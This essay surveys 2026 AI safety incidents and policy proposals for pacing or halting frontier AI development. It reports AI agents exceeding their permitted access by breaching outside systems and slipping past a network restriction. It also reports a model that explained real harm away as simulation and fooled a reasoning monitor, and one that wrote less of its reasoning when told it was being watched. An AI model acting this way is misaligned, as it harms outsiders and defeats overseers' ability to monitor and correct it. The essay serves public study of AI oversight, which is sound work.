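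Several safeguards failed together. During one of the main model's training runs, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training reinforced the behaviour. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant. The security team rebuilt the shared service and testing resumed. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. Its security alerts flagged the agents' activity on 19 July, six days after their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face.

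OpenAI's analysis offers some support for the theory. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In later tests, the instructions and software controls that OpenAI gives its public models made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. If those figures are right, ordinary precautions that OpenAI already had would probably have prevented the incident. The estimate for the monitors is probably too optimistic, though, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

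METR's investigation can't settle how well the remedies work. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective and whether the planned fixes would help. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

The incident supports the claim that developers' choices affect the risk, since better choices would have helped, but it is also evidence against relying on developers to make those choices every time. OpenAI is among the best-funded AI companies and had invested heavily in monitoring, yet it left the monitors off while testing models on their ability to break into computers.

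### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic prompted a similar debate when it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests from the same outside supplier. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

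In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in its later alignment assessment, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company could not identify a single cause in training, and its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

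The assessment also shows that one problem can defeat two safeguards. Anthropic tested the Mythos 5 incident on a newer monitor that reads models' reasoning, and the monitor missed it because it too accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. But Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, including this one.

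In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. That is real progress in a few months, but 30 percent is still a high rate for attacking an outsider's computers. Anthropic is cautious about the figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

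Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened "across the industry" and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He treats the incidents as a reason to slow down and improve safety work.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

OpenAI responded to the July incident by relying more on monitoring. It now requires monitors on the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. About a week after publishing that plan, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which means that when Astra misbehaves, its written reasoning is less likely to contain evidence of it.

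OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly means when testers tell them to. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it has found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. So the model appears to be better behaved but harder to check. That may be a good trade while the model behaves well, but it makes the developer more dependent on having trained it correctly, and the July incident began partly with a training failure.

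Researchers had expected the problem. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this form of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending its design until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Competitors can copy risky practices as easily as safe ones, and this design may also make models more efficient.

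### Is the claim argued or only asserted?

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that good operation will suffice. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he can't find an explanation of why Anthropic believes it can build much more capable AI safely, or why it would notice if it couldn't. He asks for a better safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

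The complaint is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay, which describes work that would reduce the risk but doesn't estimate by how much. Anthropic's published risk reports come closer to an argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Anthropic recognises a threshold late, it would also be late in keeping Amodei's promise to stop if necessary.

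Outsiders can only partly check such judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers.

Defenders of the operational approach reply that the companies found the 2026 incidents, disclosed them and acted on them. The record supports much of this. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" and published a detailed account. It now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for further cases and invited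 METR to investigate.

The word "found" is the weakest part of the defence. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face caught the intruders and disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used OpenAI's technical report to show that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Anthropic discovered one of its four incidents about seven months after it happened. People also can't learn from accidents unless they can recover from them. Amodei himself fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

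### From today's systems to more capable ones

Success with current models would be good evidence about later ones if the methods kept working as models improved. There are reasons to expect that some methods will. More capable models do more of the safety research, as the August study shows, and recent models from both companies misbehave less often than their predecessors in the companies' own tests. A developer could also proceed in small steps, using each generation of AI to help align a slightly more capable one.

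Errors could build up along such a chain. If, for illustration, each step had a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody noticed, ten steps would give about a 40 percent chance of at least one. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a flaw could pass from one generation to the next because everyone believes the previous step succeeded. The risk depends largely on whether the people and models doing the checking would catch the flaw later.

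The August study worked under favourable conditions. People could write tests for each failure, the monitor could read the agents' intentions in their reasoning, and the supervising model was stronger than the model it trained or almost as strong. People supervising AI much more capable than themselves could not count on any of these advantages. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats that situation as a separate research problem called scalable oversight, and the company has studied it by having weak models supervise the training of stronger ones. These experiments are useful, but people can still check their results, which they might be unable to do with superintelligence.

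Time is another difficulty. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when agents work for days, so each test of a fix will take far longer than the 30-minute runs in their study. Capabilities may improve faster than safety because feedback on them is easier to get. METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Safety work would have to speed up by a similar factor to keep up.

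Present successes therefore support the operational theory for systems whose work people can still check, provided that companies use the safeguards they have. They are much weaker evidence about systems whose work people can no longer check. A company might be unable to tell a model it had aligned from one that had learned to pass its tests, which is reason enough to doubt careful development. Some advocates of a halt make the stronger claim that nobody will solve alignment in time, but the doubt doesn't depend on that claim.

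## What can law and public oversight do short of a halt?

When OpenAI left its monitors off during the July 2026 tests, no outsider could object. A law can require safeguards, give outsiders the right to check them, and place the same burden on every competitor. By the end of 2026, governments had enacted several such laws. None slowed AI development, though the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed a way to slow it.

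### What the rules already require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to Amodei, it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

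None of these rules limits the pace of development. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but companies do not need permission to train a more capable model or to use it in their own research.

In June 2026 Amodei said that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had limited their requests mostly to transparency and other measures that would help governments react later, because most policymakers would not consider strict rules and nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He had come to think these measures were not enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he asked for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

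Anthropic published a detailed framework at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, it would require developers to report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The government could block risky models. But the framework dealt with whether individual models were safe enough, and Amodei did not call for the whole industry to slow down until September.

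### The case for slowing down

Amodei rejects the idea that AI development should have paused in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study and try to correct, so he now wants an extra year or two for that work. He also thinks the matter is more urgent now, because AI's growing role in building AI has sped up progress since the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents can do together.

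This is a good reason to want more time, but it doesn't show that pacing is better than a pause. Researchers could study today's models just as well if companies stopped building new ones. Amodei's case against stopping depends on his other claims, chiefly that authoritarian states would get ahead. Leicht (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026) adds that halting progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder. He compares pacing to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic, but warns that no one has settled what pacing means in practice or how to enforce it.

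Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing access to its work, including the training process and finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The order isn't strict, but the evaluators come first because a promise to slow down is worth little if competitors can't verify it.

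Competition law is an obstacle to agreements between companies to slow AI development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act forbids. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Congress could create a new exemption, or it could set the limit itself so that companies would not need to agree. Amodei's November essay supports the second option and proposes five principles for a federal law.

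### Assessments, tests and embedded evaluators

Amodei wants a law that would apply only to frontier companies. His first principle is that they should assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would miss much of the danger. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight, so a check before public release would have come too late.

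Anthropic's conduct gives some support to Mowshowitz's worry that companies would game such a duty. He points out in thezvi that the company wrote a compliance framework for California's law in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that a company can submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another for its real decisions. He wants independent auditors to check the assessments, but asks who would choose the auditors and decide what counts as good enough.

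The second principle, mandatory testing, raises the same difficulty. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Mowshowitz objects that the main companies already test their models and let outsiders test them, but that none of this testing is backed by enforcement. An auditor who finds a serious problem but cannot stop the model can only hope that the company listens. Amodei's proposal, however, would let the government block releases, training runs and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.

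The difficulty is then deciding what is unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, supports giving governments this power. He expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but thinks relying on them is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's safety against their own gains.

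His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield are more pessimistic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports their argument that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". A power to block helps when tests find clear danger, as they sometimes will, but it helps much less when the results are inconclusive, as those of Anthropic's biological tests were before it rewrote its safety policy.

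Amodei's third principle is to embed evaluators in AI companies. They might catch problems that a set of tests misses, because they could watch how a company trains and uses a model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving them the same full access as an employee, because they could see valuable trade secrets and because arranging access is costly and inconvenient.

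Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, so the public cannot check all the evidence behind it. An evaluator working for a regulator could see trade secrets under a legal duty of confidentiality, as bank supervisors do. The public still could not check the evidence, but the company would no longer decide how much an evaluator may see.

### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

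The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. AI companies have used models for years in routine parts of model development, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to stop them from letting each model build the next without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to try it.

To keep companies away from that point, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt, so researchers could study the new model and use it to study others.

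A 90-day wait delays progress by less than 90 days because the company keeps working with its older model. Suppose the older model doubles the speed of research compared with people working alone, and the new one would triple it. In 90 days with the older model, the company does what would have taken 60 days with the new one, so it loses 30 days. The loss grows with the gap between the models. If the new model would make research six times as fast as people working alone, the company would lose 60 days.

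In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and so fully automates their work, by about two months. It would delay a later milestone, AI that can do nearly all white-collar jobs, by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very wide distributions, and they rest on what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that the wait applies to every small improvement. A law limited to "significantly greater" capabilities would give companies a reason to improve their models in steps small enough to escape it.

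Lifland likes the method but wants a longer wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, says the proposal would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would not stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The estimates support his second point. A few months could be enough to fix a known flaw or finish a set of tests, but Amodei himself wants a year or two for alignment research.

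### Safety thresholds or limits on compute

The fifth principle would have to supply most of the remaining time. An agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model above a threshold until its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to capping compute, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. The regulator would also have to make the kind of judgement that Westover and Sheffield say nobody can make reliably.

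The AI Futures Project has concentrated on rules that are easier to check. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out tentative options in August, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing. One option is a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, during which all compute would serve customers. Another would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. A third would require companies to do their AI research with models at least nine months old. The last would cap the existential risk from each company, for example at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

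In November two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), developed the idea of dividing compute into a fuller proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research, 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on other research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration expected once AI automates AI research, by about a year. They say that would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

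If this rough estimate is right, the cap would provide several times as much time as the proposed waiting period. An auditor can also measure compute more easily than danger. Classifying the work is difficult because a method for making a model follow instructions can also make it more useful, and a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to label such work as safety research. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap unless the regulator kept lowering it.

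### OpenAI's limits and the measure behind them

OpenAI wants limits on the models themselves. In an essay of 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if its intelligence went too far beyond their understanding. One of their two principles is a limit on superintelligence that would rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. The other requires companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold, and it would apply equally to every developer.

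To define the thresholds, OpenAI proposes a measure called perplexity, combined with other tests. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

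log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that tracking this figure is key to understanding progress in AI, because other techniques mostly harness abilities that a model gains by learning to predict. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he disclosed log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI saw powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 percent at 0.99 to 45 percent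 at 0.8.

Pachocki concedes that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.7 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, so a limit at 0.7 would be a precaution against unknown abilities. He wants companies to stay above an agreed score until they can monitor models better, for instance with a method that replaces reading their written reasoning. That condition is sensible because OpenAI's own models have become much harder to monitor.

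A serious weakness of perplexity as a measure is that it covers only pretraining, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite nearly three years of progress between them, because most of the gains came from later stages of training. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models far more capable.

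Perplexity scores are also hard to compare, because developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection. One advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects gains from better algorithms. It is probably most useful as one of several warning signs.

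Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from its internal code. The plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role, so the antitrust problem would remain. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, but he wants the law to determine when a company may proceed.

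### What companies did without a law

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, testers had found that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe.

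In a further pause in late September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI presents the pause as a real competitive sacrifice and argues that a company slowing down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same. By the end of November it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "high" for self-improvement.

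Anthropic's steps came with Amodei's November essay. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and may delay it further. It also applies a 14-day waiting period to each new model that advances the frontier. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others are following, according to Diario TI, and the company has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic can drop them.

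Estimates of what this restraint achieved differ widely. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland uses a model to estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both can be right, because Amodei is describing how much of its lead Anthropic gives up, while Lifland is estimating how much extra time the world gets.

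Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept applying it while AI was taking over AI research, delaying his two milestones by about two and four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about how short the wait is. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of AI. Six 14-day waits would then delay that level by only 12 weeks, even if Anthropic did no useful capability research during them.

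Almost everything known about these measures comes from the companies. A delay is particularly hard to check, because only the company knows when it would otherwise have started. Embedded evaluators could confirm a delay if they had access to the company's plans and computing records. Even then, the restraint would apply only to companies that chose it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

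### How much safety could a slowdown buy?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what a pacing rule would have to achieve. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers one leading company during the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every intellectual task. The company divides its compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. At full speed, these uses take 45, 50 and 5 percent of its compute respectively, the period lasts 18 months, and the company's compute doubles every six months.

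Gan compares six rules, most of them adapted from the AI Futures Project's options.

| Rule | What the company must do | What a regulator must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give customers and safety research minimum shares; capability research gets the rest | How the company divides its compute |
| Pause, serving customers only | Stop capability and safety research | That no compute goes into training or improving models |
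| Pause with safety research | Move all capability compute to safety | That the work really is safety research |
| Lag on research models | Use a model several months old for capability research | Which model the researchers use |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety; leave capability research alone | How the company divides its compute |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly risk would exceed a limit, and move the freed compute to safety | The risk itself |

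Amodei's waiting period is a short version of the lag, and his safety thresholds are closest to the risk ceiling. The ceiling sets how much risk is allowed and lets the length of the delay vary. Rules that set how a company divides its compute make dates more predictable, but the level of risk then depends on how much safety researchers learn.

In the model, the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. Part of the risk builds up with every month that an AI system is in use, and part comes from each advance to a more capable system. Slowing development spreads the same advances over more months, which by itself increases the risk from use and leaves the risk from advances unchanged. A pause spent only serving customers also adds risk from use, because the current system keeps running while nobody learns to make it safer. Extra time lowers the risk only if safety research produces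 better protection during it.

Gan adds up the monthly risks into a total, H, and converts it into a probability:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed he sets the probability at 75 percent, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. He took this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and did not estimate it from data.

A regulator in the model commits to keeping the risk below about 1 percent a month and to delaying no level of capability by more than 12 months, since a longer delay could let a competitor catch up. Without further safety research, the final AI system's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's compute, so they need about 17 months. They have at most 30 months, counting 18 months of full-speed development and the 12 months of permitted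 delay.

All of this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take about 34 months, and the regulator has to break one of the two promises. No rule lets the regulator keep both if productivity is below 57 percent of the value he assumes. Chen and colleagues' experiment with AI agents gives some reason for optimism, but it measured scores on known failures, which no one can convert into a monthly risk of losing control.

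Under the most promising policy in the model, the company first stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Its compute grows in the meantime, so a company that starts a year late needs only one eighth of it for capability research instead of half, which leaves more for safety. This policy keeps both promises when productivity is within 21 percent of the minimum that any rule would need, and it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent.

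Under the version that gives all spare compute to safety, customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service to achieve that result, and everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss needs only seven and a half months of learning and gives up about 4 percent of the five-year value. Even that interruption would be far longer than any a company made in 2026.

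Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), tests a milder approach. It finds that taking compute from customers, especially early on, could lower the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Customers would lose about two months' worth of services. The two papers give the regulator different budgets, so the 51 and 8 percent figures are not strictly comparable.

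Gan's results depend on lessons from today's models continuing to protect people from later ones, an assumption that also matters for Amodei's argument. Gan finds that the regulator's promises become harder to keep when old lessons lose value. If today's models teach researchers as little about superintelligence as Amodei thinks the models of 2023 could teach them about today's, slowing down now will improve safety less than he hopes.

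### Who writes the law, and would it be enough?

Anthropic's lobbying has not matched Amodei's call for a federal minimum that states can exceed, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation. He notes that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block models except where they posed an imminent catastrophic danger. As a test, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

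The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a framework OpenAI proposed in June. OpenAI set out in detail how federal law should override state law, but said far less about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would assess models. If Congress enacted the detailed parts first, states would lose their powers before the federal system worked.

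Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of a small AI video company, fears that incumbents would write the rules for frontier developers and use them to shut others out. He also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to keep officials honest once they have the power to stop a model. Limiting the law to frontier companies spares small firms like his, but it doesn't help a firm that grows large enough to challenge the leaders. The strongest safeguard would be to have an independent agency set the thresholds and to give competitors no part in approving one another's models.

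Any strong law would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster after the Democrats' large gains in the 2026 midterm elections. But Trump opposes binding rules, and an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. The purpose of that requirement would be security, but it could also slow a careless company.

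Representative Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and prefers the ban that he and Sanders have proposed. Sanders compares the industry to a car heading for a cliff, whose driver should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Lifland reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States could manage alone before China caught up. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, however, argues that the United States could pace AI development without losing its lead.

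Amodei has not answered this objection, because he has not shown that his proposals would gain enough time. They would still be useful to someone who agrees with Casar. To enforce a ban, a government would need to know what companies are training, have inspectors inside them and have the legal power to stop a training run. The United States could start developing these capabilities under a pacing law.

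## Why do some want a halt, and how would it be enforced?

Stopping a whole industry needs a strong reason, and a halt in only one country might just change who builds superintelligence first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offers the most detailed answer to both problems. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. Other groups want to build a pause mechanism into computer chips, campaign for a treaty, or start with a law in the United States.

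### The argument for a halt

Much of the argument appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In a passage that Scher and colleagues quote, the book claims that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can reliably align superintelligence, and nobody is likely to learn how before someone builds it.
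2. A misaligned superintelligence could permanently take power from humanity, so people could not correct the mistake afterwards.
3. Competition prevents companies and countries from being careful enough, or from stopping on their own.
4. Governments must therefore stop development everywhere until researchers have solved the problem.

One argument for the alignment premise is that developers can't directly give a model a particular goal. Its behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and can't be corrected by hand like lines of code. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at much easier tasks. Users can still get around models' safeguards with carefully written prompts, and models still lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic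 are further evidence of such failures. But newer models misbehaved less often in the companies' tests, so both sides can cite the trend, and nobody has direct evidence about superintelligence.

The evidence for the premise about competition is stronger. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the AI race because it would happen without him. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 for dropping its pledge to pause. Companies' pauses later that year were partial and mostly lasted weeks.

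The claim that failure is irreversible matters most, because it means the alignment premise doesn't have to be nearly certain. Suppose developers had a 90 percent chance of aligning the first superintelligence. If they could repair a failure, the remaining 10 percent would be a reason for care, as with a new aircraft design. If a failure would kill everyone, a 10 percent chance amounts to about 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. Scher and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they call even a 10 percent risk unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents, all researchers at top AI conferences, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. Such figures are opinions, since no one has a tested way to estimate the risk, but they show that a reader can reject the book's confidence and still find its conclusion reasonable.

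Irreversibility is also open to dispute. Today's AI systems could not take over if they tried, so developers can learn from their failures. At some point a system, or many systems acting together, will be able to take over, and the methods researchers have developed by then must work the first time. People who favour careful development can reply that the first system able to take over may closely resemble the one before it, so the same methods would probably work on both. This reply is strongest if capabilities grow slowly and much weaker if AI starts to improve itself, which Scher and colleagues think could produce superintelligence within months or a couple of years.

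The length of a halt depends on whether AI could solve alignment itself, which is also disputed. One plan they discuss would have AI systems do ten years' worth of humanity's research in one year, under controls meant to get useful work even from misaligned systems. They grant that this might work if the developer were cautious enough, but call it an "irresponsible gamble", because an AI capable enough to solve alignment may also be capable enough to be dangerous. Chen and colleagues' later experiment with AI agents makes a shorter halt look somewhat more promising, but it doesn't answer this objection, because it covered only failures that people already knew how to measure.

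The argument also assumes that a halt would not create comparable dangers, such as a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended.

### Four ways governments could respond

MIRI's researchers defend a halt partly by comparing it with the alternatives. Barnett and Scher describe four trajectories and rate each one's risk of the four catastrophes they most want to avoid.

| Trajectory | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
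|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI together, and probably use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies make most decisions, much as they do now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries keep AI weak by threatening to attack one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

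The national project draws on ideas from Amodei and from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an influential series of essays on AI in 2024. The United States would have to stay ahead, protect its secrets, avoid provoking a war, align its systems and turn its lead into a lasting advantage. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, from April 2026, argues that even an American victory would be unstable, because the AI systems would end up with the power. Readers who think the United States could align its systems have no reason to accept this, so MIRI's low opinion of the national project depends heavily on the premise that alignment would fail.

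If governments regulate AI lightly, Barnett and Scher expect companies to release very capable models that anyone, including terrorists, can download. Some people would respond by investing heavily in defensive technology, but Barnett and Scher doubt this would be enough because biological weapons, for example, appear much easier to make than to defend against.

If countries relied on sabotaging each other's AI projects, AI companies would need security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt a project. Countries might also build dangerous systems for economic reasons, even if they had given up seeking a military advantage.

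These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they favour a halt because the table appears to rate one that works. The table lists "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks, but a failed attempt could leave the world in one of the other three situations, with less trust than before. The paper also predates the pacing proposals of 2026. A law that let the US government block dangerous training runs while development continued would be much stricter than a light touch, and it doesn't fit any of the other descriptions either.

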